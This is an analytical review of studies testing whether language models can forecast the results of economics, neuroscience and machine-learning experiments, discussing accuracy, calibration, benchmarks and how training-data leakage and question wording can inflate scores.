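GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 could be tested on results from January 2026 onwards. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 have reported cutoffs in January, so their window starts in February. The window for GPT-6 Astra starts in May, the day after its reported cutoff. The three windows contain 36, 32 and 21 papers respectively. Because the later windows are subsets of the earlier ones, Vivalt can compare all six models on the same questions from May onwards.

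The three newest models have almost no gap between their training cutoffs and the start of the window. If Astra's training data run a few weeks past the reported date, some of the May results were published before its actual cutoff. The gap is eight months for Opus 4.6 and 19 months for GPT-5.1, so these older models are useful for checking the newer ones.

In the October version, Vivalt sent identical requests twice, and the two sets of forecasts had an average correlation of 0.97. Changing the instructions had little effect. Five alternative prompts, including one asking for a comparison with similar studies and one asking the model to combine several scenarios, did not consistently improve accuracy. In November, lowering the reasoning setting changed the error by −3.5% to +9.1%, depending on the model and window.

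### How accurate the forecasts were

Vivalt averaged the squared errors within each paper and then gave every paper equal weight. For the May window, with 862 questions from 21 papers, this gives:

| Forecaster | Reported cutoff | MSE | Reduction from always predicting zero | Reduction from mean of other papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.0299 | 25% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.0226 | 44% | 35% |
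| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.0233 | 42% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.0226 | 44% | 35% |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.0235 | 41% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.0213 | 47% | 39% |
| Mean of other papers | | 0.0348 | 13% | |
| Always predicting zero | | 0.0400 | | |

All six models did better than both benchmarks. Errors were larger over the longer windows. From January onwards, they were 0.0323 for GPT-5.5, 0.0327 for Opus 4.6 and 0.0398 for GPT-5.1.

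Astra's MSE is 39% lower than that of the mean of the other papers, but the square root of its MSE, which is in SD units, is only 22% lower (0.146 SD against 0.187 SD). Part of the remaining error is sampling noise in the published estimates.

Most individual predictions were closer than these averages suggest. In the October version, Astra's median absolute error was 0.054 SD, compared with 0.092 SD for the mean of the other papers. A few large misses raise the MSE because squaring gives them more weight. If a model's MSE on one paper is 0.20, that paper adds 0.20/21 = 0.0095 to the model's average, which is nearly half of Astra's overall MSE.

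The predictions were also about the right size. Vivalt grouped the forecasts by magnitude, compared the average forecast with the average result in each group, and judged them relatively well calibrated. GPT-4's simulated effects were too large and had to be multiplied by 0.56 to fit the real ones. Asking for the effect directly seems to avoid much of this exaggeration, although the newer models and different studies may explain part of the improvement.

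The two benchmarks are fairly weak. The second predicts, for each paper, the average effect in all the other papers. This gives it some advantage, since a forecaster at the time would not have known those results. But an average across unrelated outcomes is a poor guide when a good result can be either positive or negative. If one programme reduces loneliness by 0.1 SD and another raises test scores by 0.1 SD, the average effect is zero, even though each improved its outcome by 0.1 SD. Vivalt describes reversing signs so that positive means good, but only for a chart of the effects. If the benchmark used the original signs, a forecaster who assumed that every programme helps a little might have beaten it. Comparing the models with that simple rule would better test whether they know anything about particular programmes.

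The forecast errors are too large to generally support Vivalt's conclusion that, if models can predict results this well, economists may be learning too little from research that only modestly changes expectations. Astra's forecast is about as informative as an experiment with 4/0.0213 = 188 people, or somewhat more after allowing for sampling noise, using the same calculation as for GPT-4's rescaled predictions, which were on a par with an experiment on about 90 people. That is valuable to an official who has no evidence, but many studies in the sample have thousands of participants and measure their effects far more precisely.

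### Whether the models know when they are unsure

For five of the six models, the 80% intervals contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the reported effects. GPT-5.1's contained only 65.3%, so it was clearly overconfident. When Vivalt sorted the questions into five groups by interval width, the groups with wide intervals generally had the largest gaps between forecast and result.

Interval widths could help a funder decide which programme to trial. If a model predicts 0.05 SD for two programmes, with a narrow interval for the first and a wide one for the second, the funder would probably learn more from a trial of the second. Some of the link between wide intervals and large errors may reflect scale, because programmes with large expected effects leave more room for both. Vivalt's grouping does not separate this scale effect from a model's ability to estimate how predictable a particular study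 is.

The upper end of the interval can also change which programme looks best. Suppose a model predicts 0.10 SD for a reminder letter, with a 90th percentile of 0.15, and 0.08 SD for a mentoring scheme, with a 90th percentile of 0.40. A government that can run only one programme should probably choose the letter, but a foundation that can try many and expand only the successful ones may prefer mentoring. In the October version, ranking by the 90th percentile instead of the average changed 24% to 56% of the selections in the top tenth.

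Good overall coverage does not prove that the 90th percentile is reliable. An 80% interval could cover 80% of results while nearly all the misses lie above it, and a foundation looking for exceptional programmes would need to know that.

### Comparison with a meta-analysis

A policymaker with no trial of a programme would often look at earlier trials of similar programmes. A meta-analysis averages their results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. To test how well this average predicts the result of a new study, Vivalt reused a dataset assembled for a 2020 paper. The dataset covers 20 development interventions, such as cash transfers, and contains 47 combinations of intervention and outcome with at least three studies each. For each combination, Vivalt left out one study at a time, predicted its effect from the others and recorded the error.

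The resulting MSE was 0.0949, more than four times Astra's. But effects in the older studies were larger, so any forecaster would likely make larger errors on them. Vivalt therefore shrank the older effects and predictions until their typical size matched that of the effects in the 2026 studies. For the May window, this reduced the meta-analysis's MSE to 0.0352, almost the same as the MSE for the mean of the other papers.

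Astra's error is also 39% lower than the meta-analysis's, but the comparison rests on few studies. If the two methods were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time (p = 0.116). None of the six models had a significantly lower error than the meta-analysis at the 5% level in the May window, though four out of five did in the February window. Using only combinations with at least five studies hardly changed the results.

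A better meta-analysis could also take account of how studies differ. Vivalt describes this with two equations:

Y = θ + u

θ = α + Xβ + e

Here Y is a study's estimated effect, θ is its true effect and u is sampling noise. X represents study characteristics, such as whether a government or a charity ran the programme, and α and β describe the average effect and how it varies with those characteristics. The term e is the part of the true effect that the characteristics do not explain, and its variance is τ². Knowing more about why programmes work better in some places would reduce τ² and improve the predictions.

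To match Astra, the meta-analysis would need to cut τ² by at least about 40% (1 − 0.0213/0.0352). The actual cut would have to be larger, because reducing τ² does not reduce sampling noise. In the older data, the most useful single characteristic cut τ² by about 10% in the median combination and 20% on average. The models may therefore draw on more than a conventional analysis would, but this evidence is indirect because the meta-analyses and the models predicted different studies. A direct test would collect the earlier trials on each of the 36 papers' topics and have both methods predict the same results.

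### Searching for leaked results

Vivalt excluded papers with early public traces of their findings, but it is hard to find every trace. At least four of the papers excluded in November had been in the October sample of 33, which had already been through a web search. These papers include a study of whether AI helps students learn, which had a conference abstract, and one on risk scores in child-protection investigations, where an author's public remarks may have concerned a different programme. The late exclusions suggest that a few more papers with early traces may remain.

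A model that has memorised a paper might reproduce its numbers almost exactly, so Vivalt also had another language model look for papers with many near-perfect predictions and inspect each case. Many such predictions have an innocent explanation, such as a forecast of almost zero for an intervention that did almost nothing. The check is better at catching memorised numbers than vaguer knowledge, because a model that has only read that a programme "had no effect" could forecast its effects well without being suspiciously exact.

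Even several leaked papers would not necessarily overturn the result. If Astra had seen the results of k of the 21 papers in the May window and predicted them perfectly, its average error on the rest would be 0.0213 × 21/(21 − k). With k = 2, this is 0.0235. Assuming the stronger benchmark's error stays at 0.0348, Astra's error would reach it only when k is about eight, more than a third of the papers. Three leaked papers would be enough to erase GPT-5.1's smaller lead.

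Vivalt applied a similar idea to the actual errors. Vivalt removed up to half of the sample, starting with the papers that a model predicted best, and recalculated the model's MSE and the mean benchmark at each step. This test is deliberately biased against the model, because it removes successes due to skill along with any due to leakage. Losing the lead therefore does not necessarily mean that results leaked, but if the model keeps its lead, a handful of leaked papers cannot be the cause.

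### What GPT-5.1 adds

The stronger evidence against leakage comes from the oldest model, GPT-5.1. Its training data end in September 2024 and OpenAI released it in November 2025, so the test meets even the strict rule that results must appear after a model's release. On results from May 2026 onwards, its error was still 25% lower than that of always predicting zero and 14% lower than that of predicting the mean of the other papers. Memorised results seem unlikely to explain this.

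GPT-5.1's lead shrinks to about 4% when each question, rather than each paper, has equal weight. The lead also doesn't rule out help from the study plans, since all the models received the same ones. It does show that a language model can forecast some effects better than a naive rule without having seen the results in training.

It gives less evidence about why the newer models did better. Astra's error was 29% lower than GPT-5.1's, which could reflect greater skill, more recent knowledge or leakage. More recent knowledge is a plausible explanation because at least five of the 21 papers study people using AI tools, including an AI tutor and an assistant for drafting patents. A model trained on data up to September 2024 has little information about how well recent tools work.

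Opus 4.6, with training data up to August 2025, had an MSE of 0.0226, achieving 85% of the improvement from GPT-5.1 to Astra. Most of that improvement therefore doesn't require information from the eight months before the window, so leakage from those months can't be the main reason the newer models beat the benchmarks. Opus 4.6's training data could still have included an early seminar talk, since some of the experiments had finished years before.

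### Results inside the study plans

A plan can contain findings, because researchers often run a small pilot study first and describe the results when they explain their design. Two papers with pilot findings in their plans supply 594 of the 862 questions in the May window. One is an experiment with newspaper subscriptions in Brazil (319 questions), and the other is an audit of US nursing homes (275). The Brazilian plan reported how many people redeemed a coupon in the pilot and how much news they read.

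This information isn't leakage, because a forecaster could read it in the plan before the main study. But it changes the task. A model told that 30% of people redeemed a coupon in a pilot has to judge whether the figure will be similar in a larger sample, which may be easier than predicting it from a description of the coupon.

Each paper counts equally, which limits the influence of these questions. A third study with pilot findings, on whether conversations with an AI reduce loneliness, adds 17 questions to the May window. Even if Astra had predicted all three papers perfectly, its average error on the other 18 papers would be 0.0213 × 21/18 = 0.0249. That is still well below the benchmarks for the full sample, although leaving out the three papers would change the benchmarks too.

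Pilot findings can also mislead. In the nursing-home audit, researchers sent admission enquiries that differed in the patient's race, payer and medical condition. The plan reported pilot differences by race of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points on three measures of how the homes responded. A later funding proposal, *Estimating Selective Admissions in Nursing Homes* (J-PAL, a network that runs and funds randomised evaluations), described preliminary results from the full audit. Homes were less available to patients on Medicaid and to those with memory problems, but there was no difference by race. If half of the homes respond favourably, a gap of 15 points is 0.3 SD. A model that used the pilot to predict this gap would have a squared error of 0.09 if the true difference is zero, four times Astra's average squared error.

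The same proposal is undated, so it may or may not have been public before May 2026. If it was, the study's main findings were available too early and Vivalt's rule would exclude all 275 questions. According to the AEA RCT Registry entry for *Measuring selective admissions in nursing homes*, the team conducted the audit from March to August 2025. The plan is dated September 2024, but Vivalt's appendix gives May 13, 2026 as the date of first registration, so the public registration came about nine months after the team had finished collecting data. Removing the paper would raise Astra's average error to 0.0224 at most, so the headline result does not depend on it.

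Researchers also edit registrations after an experiment. The discount experiment took place in October 2020, but the team revised its AEA RCT Registry entry, *Nonlinear Pricing and Revealed Salience* (2026), on June 22, 2026, according to the entry's change log. They added the distribution of basket values to the planned outcomes and put "revealed salience" in the title. The paper's main finding concerns how spending clusters around the threshold, so both changes hint at the result. Vivalt's appendix lists this revised version for the study. The edits probably reveal little about the only question scored, which concerned the probability of buying, but they would help with a question about spending near the threshold.

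Vivalt removed more obvious clues by hand. A plan for a study of the AI tutor Khanmigo, posted in May 2026, included tables with the number of pupils in the final sample and the time they had spent on the platform. The plan for a study of foundational skills gave uptake and the control group's final results. Vivalt deleted both sets of figures before any model wrote questions or made forecasts. Anyone building a larger backtest would need to do the same for every plan, or restrict the models to the version of each plan that was public before the study began.

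The models that wrote the questions could also have leaked results. Astra reviewed all the questions, including those about results from January to April 2026, which may be in its training data. If that data included a paper's finding of a striking effect among women, Astra might have been more likely to suggest a question about women, and the existence of that question would be a clue. Astra's reported cutoff makes this unlikely for the May window, but Vivalt gives no cutoff for Opus 5, which wrote the first drafts. The large number of questions reduces the risk, because when questions cover almost every group and outcome in a plan, the inclusion of any particular one reveals little.

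### How much depends on a few papers

The 862 questions in the May window come from 21 papers and are far from independent. Questions about the same experiment share participants, an intervention and a setting, so a model that misjudges the intervention will get many of them wrong. The effective sample size is therefore closer to 21 than to 862.

Weighting papers equally keeps the Brazilian study from dominating the score, but it gives papers with few questions a lot of influence. Four of the 21 papers have only one question each, and those four questions make up 19% of the score. The question about the online shop counts as much as all 319 questions about newspaper subscriptions combined. Weighting questions equally would instead give the Brazilian study and the nursing-home audit 69% of the score. Neither weighting is clearly right, and the choice matters, since GPT-5.1's lead is much smaller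 when questions are weighted equally.

The two versions of Vivalt's paper allow a further check. Between October and November, 8 papers left the January sample and 11 joined it. The models stayed the same, but the results for the May window changed considerably:

| MSE in the May window | October (20 papers) | November (21 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0286 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0350 | 0.0226 |
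| GPT-5.5 | 0.0307 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0308 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0236 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0218 | 0.0213 |
| Mean of other papers | 0.0463 | 0.0348 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.0507 | 0.0400 |

Differences between individual models changed too much between versions to support a ranking. GPT-5.1 was more accurate than Opus 4.6 in October, but Opus 4.6 was ahead by 24% in November. Fable 5 had a clear lead over Opus 4.8 in the first version and none in the second. The models' advantage over the benchmarks was more stable, although Astra's reduction in MSE relative to the mean of other papers fell from 53% to 39%. Astra had the lowest error both times, which is some evidence that it is the best of the six.

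Vivalt also observed in October that more capable models tended to forecast better. The November figures support this less strongly. Five models with cutoffs from August 2025 to April 2026 have errors between 0.0213 and 0.0235, and only GPT-5.1 falls outside that range. Greater general ability may still improve forecasts, but 21 papers are too few to measure gains this small.

The meta-analysis comparison is similarly sensitive. The rescaled error of the older meta-analyses is 0.0752 for the January window and 0.0475 for the February window, even though the two windows share 32 papers. Since Vivalt scaled the older effects to the size of the new ones, the four papers from January must have reported unusually large effects. One of them is a field experiment in India on supervised use of the online learning platform Khan Academy, and its title includes the phrase "massive learning gains."

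### Detailed plans and missing human forecasts

In October, Vivalt found that models did better on studies with longer plans, both among studies with a full pre-analysis plan and among those with only a shorter registration. Vivalt interprets this to mean that researchers could get better forecasts simply by writing fuller descriptions. The extra detail presumably does help, since a model given the dose, the setting and the exact wording of an outcome has less to infer.

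Longer plans may also come from studies that are easier to predict for other reasons. A team that writes 40 pages may have run a pilot, chosen a familiar intervention or recruited a large sample, which makes the published estimate less noisy. Testers could separate these explanations by giving a model the full plan of a study and a shortened version on separate occasions, then comparing its errors on the same questions. Until someone does this, the accuracy of forecasts from detailed plans is weak evidence of how well a model would do with the two-paragraph description that an official might supply.

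People did not forecast the same questions, so it is unknown whether a panel of economists with the same plans would have done better or worse than Astra. DellaVigna and Vivalt have forecasts from people for 100 other projects, but comparing errors across different studies would mix up the forecasters' skill with the difficulty of the questions. Vivalt argues that a forecast is useful if it improves on what decision-makers would otherwise believe, but this test compared the models only with simple rules and averages of past studies.

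## Choice questions built from published findings

Testers can also start from a finished paper, turn one of its findings into a question and mix the true answer with false ones. Vivalt lost about 90% of the questions written from study plans, mostly because the papers reported no matching number. Questions written from a published finding always have a reported result to check against. Scoring is also easy, since the model either picks the true finding or doesn't. But whoever writes the question already knows the answer and can hint at it in the wording.

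### Field experiments in economics

Chen and colleagues searched 6,544 papers from leading economics journals, dated 2000 to 2024, for field experiments. After two rounds of screening by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and a manual check, 276 remained. Claude summarised each experiment's goal, treatments, outcomes, participants, duration and procedure, and listed its conclusions separately. For each conclusion, it then wrote a reversed version and a version stating that there was no relationship.

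The researchers discarded 377 conclusions that were incomprehensible or did not appear in the paper, which left 1,261. They removed the numbers from 86 of these, so a finding that job training raises income by 30% became one that it raises income. OpenAI's GPT models read the summary and the three options, listed in random order, and chose one option. They did this 20 times for each conclusion.

GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time when it first had to name the decisive considerations, and 75% of the time when it answered directly. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 68% and 61%, respectively. Random guessing would give 33%.

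The models tended to repeat their mistakes. They were right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. Asking a model the same question again is therefore a poor check, because it may give the same wrong answer 20 times.

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues say that experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas are especially hard to predict. Their regression provides little support for this claim. No topic, including gender, had a significant effect on accuracy by itself, although the analysis was poorly suited to finding one because the topic shares for each conclusion add up to 100%, which makes their separate effects almost impossible to estimate. Some models did better on positive findings about ethnicity than on negative ones. A similar pattern for social norms was clear only for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For GPT-4o with the better prompt,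 which produced the 78%, topic and tone together explained under 2% of the variation in accuracy, which could be due to chance.

Almost all of these papers could have been in GPT-4o's training data. The model's reported training cutoff is October 2023, so only the papers from the last weeks of 2023 and from 2024 were published in a journal after it. Chen and colleagues do not say in their text how many papers are from 2024, but an even spread over 25 years would mean about 11 of the 276. They checked for memorisation by comparing accuracy by year, found it was highest for 2024, and concluded that memorisation was not a serious concern.

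This check relies on journal dates, but economists usually circulate their papers for years before a journal publishes them. If the studies are dated by when they first appeared publicly, few or none of the results may postdate GPT-4o's training cutoff. The 78% is best read as accuracy on studies that could have been in the model's training data.

### What always answering "positive" would score

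Suppose a test contains 100 published findings, of which 75 are positive effects and 25 are negative. Always answering "positive" scores 75%, so a model that scores 78% has improved on this rule by only 3 of a possible 25 points. But that model might get 80% of the positive findings and 72% of the negative ones right. The rule gets every negative finding wrong, so only the model would be useful to someone worried that a policy will do harm.

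Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4o with older GPT models but not with a rule that always gives the same answer. Such a rule could score much higher than 33% on their questions if most of the conclusions report increases. A forecaster could also improve its odds by never choosing "no relationship", since authors rarely present the absence of an effect as a main conclusion.

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers that appeared as National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working papers and later in a top economics or finance journal. Each finding consists of a treatment, an outcome, a short description of the setting and one of four labels: a significant positive effect, a significant negative effect, no significant effect, or mixed results. Language models extracted the findings and filtered them for quality. Three economics professors reviewed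 a sample and approved 87% of the findings in it that had passed the filter.

In the October 2026 version, 19 models predicted the label for 1,807 of these findings. The best scores were 83.9% in economics, by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and 83.1% in finance, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average accuracy varied enormously by label:

| Reported effect | Economics | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80.3% | 80.6% |
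| Negative | 66.2% | 64.5% |
| No significant effect | 18.1% | 10.0% |
| Mixed | 13.7% | 24.9% |
| All findings | 69.0% | 67.5% |

Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, got 57.0% of the economics questions right, probably by answering "positive" nearly every time. Its macro-F1, which measures how well a model does on each label and gives all four labels equal weight, was only 0.183. If a share p of the findings is positive, a forecaster who always answers "positive" gets an F1 of 2p/(1 + p) on that label and zero on the other three. With p = 0.57, the average is 0.726/4 = 0.18, almost exactly Llama's score, so about 57% of the economics findings seem to be positive. The average model was only 12 points better than always answering "positive", while Gemini 3 Flash was 27 points better.

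The failure on null results is serious for anyone choosing policies, because the most useful forecast is often that a programme will probably do nothing. The failure is partly due to labelling results by statistical significance. An effect of 0.1 SD is significant in a study with a standard error of 0.03 SD but not in one with a standard error of 0.08 SD. A model that isn't given the sample size can't tell which of these results is significant, even if it predicts the effect perfectly.

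### Accuracy on newer economics papers

Lee and colleagues split their results by date for a harder task, in which the model is also given the finding of a related study. For example, it might be told that higher subsidies increased the take-up of crop insurance in China and have to predict their effect on health insurance in Massachusetts. Simply copying the sign of the related study also does well here, giving the right answer for 70.1% of the 415 questions, compared with an average of 74.7% for the models. On the 124 questions where the two studies disagreed, the models' average accuracy was 55.8% without the related finding and 44.3% with it.

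To test for memorisation, they added 101 questions about NBER papers issued after August 31, 2025. Average accuracy fell from 77.9% to 73.2% for the 12 proprietary models and rose from 69.4% to 70.4% for the seven open-weight ones. The NBER date is a much better guide to when a result became public than the journal's date, although some of these papers may have circulated even earlier.

These small differences are hard to interpret. With 101 questions, a single model's accuracy has a standard error of at least 4 points, and the changes for individual models ranged from −21 to +8 points. The mix of answers may also have changed. Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy fell by 16 points, though the model is unlikely to have memorised the older papers. The split suggests that the models keep most of their accuracy on this task with newer papers, but it doesn't show how much of that accuracy goes beyond copying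 the sign of the related study.

Some of the models can certainly identify the older papers. Lee and colleagues gave each model the setting, treatment and outcome of 68 findings and asked which paper each came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly named the title, an author and the journal for 78% of them. The correlation between recognising a paper and correctly predicting its result was only 0.01, but with 68 findings the standard error is about 0.12, so the test could easily miss a modest link. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was 8 points lower on the newer papers. GPT-5.2's fell by a similar amount even though it had recognised only 7% of the papers, so something other than memory could explain the drops.

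### How the wording gives the answer away

Restricting a test to new papers stops a model from remembering the answer, but the question can still reveal it. A tester who works from a finished paper will mostly ask about its headline findings, so a question about small firms suggests that there was an effect among them. Vivalt's questions, by contrast, covered so much of each study plan that the existence of any one question revealed little.

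The wording of the options can also reveal the answer. For example, a paper might find that employees worked less after learning that their colleagues earned more, especially when the difference seemed unjustified. If the tester reverses only the direction of the effect, the false option will be that employees worked harder, especially when the difference seemed unjustified. The last clause makes sense only in the true version, so a careful reader could pick the right option without knowing anything about wages.

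Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took precautions against this in BrainBench, the test that inspired Chen's false options. Neuroscientists changed the results in 200 abstracts published in 2023, for instance from "increases" to "decreases", but left the background and methods alone. They had to change every later phrase that would reveal the original result. The researchers then used each language model to calculate how predictable the wording of each version was, and counted the more predictable version as the model's choice. Fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts.

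To look for memorised abstracts, Luo and colleagues compared how well a model predicted a text with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. If a model predicts a text well even though the text is hard to compress, it has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address fitted this pattern, but the abstracts did not. However, for models with known training data, articles in the data scored much like articles outside it, so the test can't rule out that a model was trained on an abstract once. Two other results are more convincing evidence against memorisation. Models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, and a small model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, with the test abstracts excluded, also beat the experts.

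The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with altered results, so they must have used the rest of the abstract. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the models connect methods with results, but the background section may also have hinted at the results, because scientists write it when they already know what they found. For example, an abstract that opens with evidence that a brain region suppresses fear leads the reader to expect a result in which it does. A forecaster working before the experiment would not have had that introduction.

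There is also some doubt about what skill the score reflects. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards did about as well on BrainBench as models trained on normal text. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports no significant difference, in a more tightly controlled comparison. In the earlier experiment, the models largely agreed with each other about which abstracts were hard (an average correlation of 0.69) but hardly at all with human experts (0.09). They evidently rely on patterns in the text that experts don't use, which may include both real regularities of neuroscience and habits of scientific writing.

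Showing models the options also usually raises their accuracy. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from papers published after March 31, 2025. Some are multiple-choice, and others require a number or an explanation. Overall accuracy was between 14% and 26% for the 15 models and about 20% for human experts. When the researchers removed the options from the multiple-choice questions, accuracy dropped for almost every family of models. Someone planning a new experiment has no list containing the true result, so accuracy without options is closer to what that person can expect.

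Testers can check whether a model relies on shortcuts. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) had language models predict which of two methods from the same AI paper performed better on a set of benchmarks. Authors usually describe their own method at length and older competitors in a sentence or two, so length alone could reveal the winner. Wen and colleagues therefore summarised the older methods from the papers that introduced them. They also compared accuracy on pairs where the longer description won with accuracy on pairs where it lost. In another test, they added the names of famous laboratories to the losing methods. Their system, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on past comparisons, was slightly sensitive to length but otherwise robust.

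The system was right 77% of the time on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method came out after GPT-4.1's cutoff. On a separate set of 35 unpublished ideas, it was right 63.6% of the time. The second set is small and may have been harder, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of wording or leakage. Still, the lower score is a reason to expect such a system to do worse on ideas that nobody has yet written up as a success.

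### Machine-learning experiments with new results

For *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues ran new experiments rather than using any published results. The models predicted a number that the researchers could score for both direction and size, so the study is also useful for comparing how well models predict each.

The experiments used eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction program. For each competition, Bansal and colleagues chose a middling program. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed ideas for changing it, such as adding a second model and averaging the two sets of predictions, then implemented the ideas and ran the resulting code. Of the 288 ideas, 269 were usable. Five models then predicted each new score from the existing program,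 its score, the idea and the new code. To make score changes comparable across competitions, the researchers divided each one by the standard deviation (σ) of the changes in its competition.

They also dealt with the base rate, by asking for ideas that would improve the score in half of the cases and for plausible ideas that would worsen it in the other half. Going by the rates they report, about 43% of all ideas improved the score, so a forecaster who always answered "worse" would be right at most 57% of the time. Someone who knew only what each idea was meant to do would be right up to 74% of the time. The forecasting models did not have this information, though they may sometimes have guessed it from the idea. These are their results:

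| Forecasting model | Correct direction | R² | Slope, predicted on actual | Slope, actual on predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

R² is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes. Kimi K3 got the direction right for more than two-thirds of the ideas, but its predictions accounted for 13% of the variation in the results (an R² of 0.13). Opus 5.5 got the direction right 13 percentage points more often, and its R² was nearly four times as high. Scoring only the direction would have hidden most of the difference between the two models.

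No model could have read these results, because they did not exist until the researchers ran the experiments. But the competitions are old, and people have discussed them in public for years. In one of them, the task is to predict which requests for a free pizza on an online forum succeed. Fable 5.1 suggested using a column with the name of the person who gave the pizza, which nearly reveals the answer. The score rose by 2.75σ, compared with the rise of 2.96σ that Opus 5.5 had predicted and the fall of 0.54σ that Kimi K3 had predicted. Opus may have inferred the gain from the column's name or remembered it from a discussion of the competition, and only the first ability would help with a new problem.

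### Direction, size and confidence

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes in the fourth column that all five models underestimate how much an idea will change the score. Among ideas that actually improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted an average improvement of about 1.2σ. But one would expect this even from an excellent forecaster, because ideas with very large improvements include some that got lucky, and nobody can predict luck. If a forecaster's predictions are right on average at every level, this slope equals R², which would be 0.49 for Opus 5.5, and its actual slope is higher.

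Someone using a forecast needs the opposite slope, which gives the average actual change per unit of predicted change. The two slopes multiply to R², so for Opus 5.5 this slope is 0.49/0.61 = 0.80. When Opus 5.5 predicts a change of 1σ, the actual change is about 0.8σ on average. By this measure, all five models overestimate the size of changes by a quarter or more. GPT-4's simulated treatment effects err in the same direction, but by more.

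Choice questions about direction can't reveal errors in the size of a predicted effect. A model that correctly answers that tutoring raises test scores gets full marks whether it would predict a gain of 0.01 SD or 0.5 SD, but a school deciding whether to pay for tutors needs to know how large the gain is. Direction is also least informative when the effect is close to zero, because the sign of the published estimate may be due to chance. All five models in the machine-learning study predicted direction more accurately once the researchers left out changes smaller than 0.25σ.

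High accuracy doesn't show that a model can judge how likely each answer is to be right. Suppose two models both choose correctly 80% of the time, but one always states 80% confidence and the other 99%. The first has a Brier score of 0.16 and the second a worse score of 0.196. In Sehwag and colleagues' test, the models were right about 20% of the time regardless of how confident they were. Human experts were no more accurate overall, but they were right about 80% of the time on questions they considered very feasible to answer without running the experiment, and only 5% of the time on those they considered impossible. The result was more favourable on BrainBench, where the models were right more often when the two versions of an abstract differed more in how surprising they were. Those differences can therefore rank answers by reliability, but the result doesn't show that a model could give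 each answer an accurate probability.

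## How results reach a model before the test

A finding can reach a model through its training data, a search tool, or the question itself. Testers have some defence against each, but researchers have properly tested only a few of these defences, with mixed results.

### Training data from after the cutoff

Developers usually train a model first on a huge body of text, then on smaller sets of examples and human ratings that teach it to give useful answers. According to Paleka and colleagues, the stated cutoff may cover only the first stage, so the model can learn newer facts from the second.

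Paleka and colleagues give the example of the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has an official cutoff of October 2023. When they asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. After they added an instruction stating that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15, and the correct summit. The meeting wasn't announced until November 8, but newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October, and Paleka and colleagues concede that the model could have guessed the date. The case therefore doesn't prove that the training data ran past the official cutoff. It does suggest that testers shouldn't rely on a model's denial, since one added sentence changed the answer.

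A single cutoff date is also a simplification. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasters, cites evidence that the effective cutoff varies between sources and topics. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, found an example in OLMo 2, an open model whose training data anyone can search. The statements and minutes of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee in those data stop on November 2, 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. An effective cutoff earlier than the stated one can't leak results, but it makes the model's knowledge less current than the tester assumes.

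One defence is to exclude results published in the first few months after the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues call this buffer prudent and think it might be enough in practice. A stricter rule is to count only results that appeared after the model's release. GPT-5.1 came out 14 months after its cutoff, so the stricter rule discards 14 months of studies, compared with three for a three-month buffer. For models with a shorter gap between cutoff and release, the two rules discard about the same number of studies.

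Either can remove many papers from the test. Moving the start of Vivalt's window from January to May 2026 removed 15 of the 36 papers, or almost four a month. At that rate, a three-month buffer for GPT-6 Astra would remove about 11 of the remaining 21. On the day a model comes out, the strict rule leaves no papers to test it on.

Even results published after a model's release date can reach it if the provider later adds them to its standing instructions. The instructions in Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office on January 20, 2025, although the model's training cutoff was November 2024. Testers can avoid this by querying the model directly with their own instructions.

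### Findings that circulate before publication

A result can be public long before its journal date, as happened with the research on simulated survey participants. The working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues came out in 2024, two years before the *Nature* version. If a tester goes by the *Nature* date and asks a model with a December 2025 cutoff how well GPT-4 predicts survey experiments, the model may have been trained on the working paper, which contains the answer. The number of effects also changed between versions, so a tester who looks for the exact published figures in the model's answer could miss the leak.

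Such delays are routine. The paper by Paleka and colleagues circulated in 2025 but appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Registry entries are also an unreliable guide to dates, as the nursing-home audit and the discount experiment in Vivalt's sample showed.

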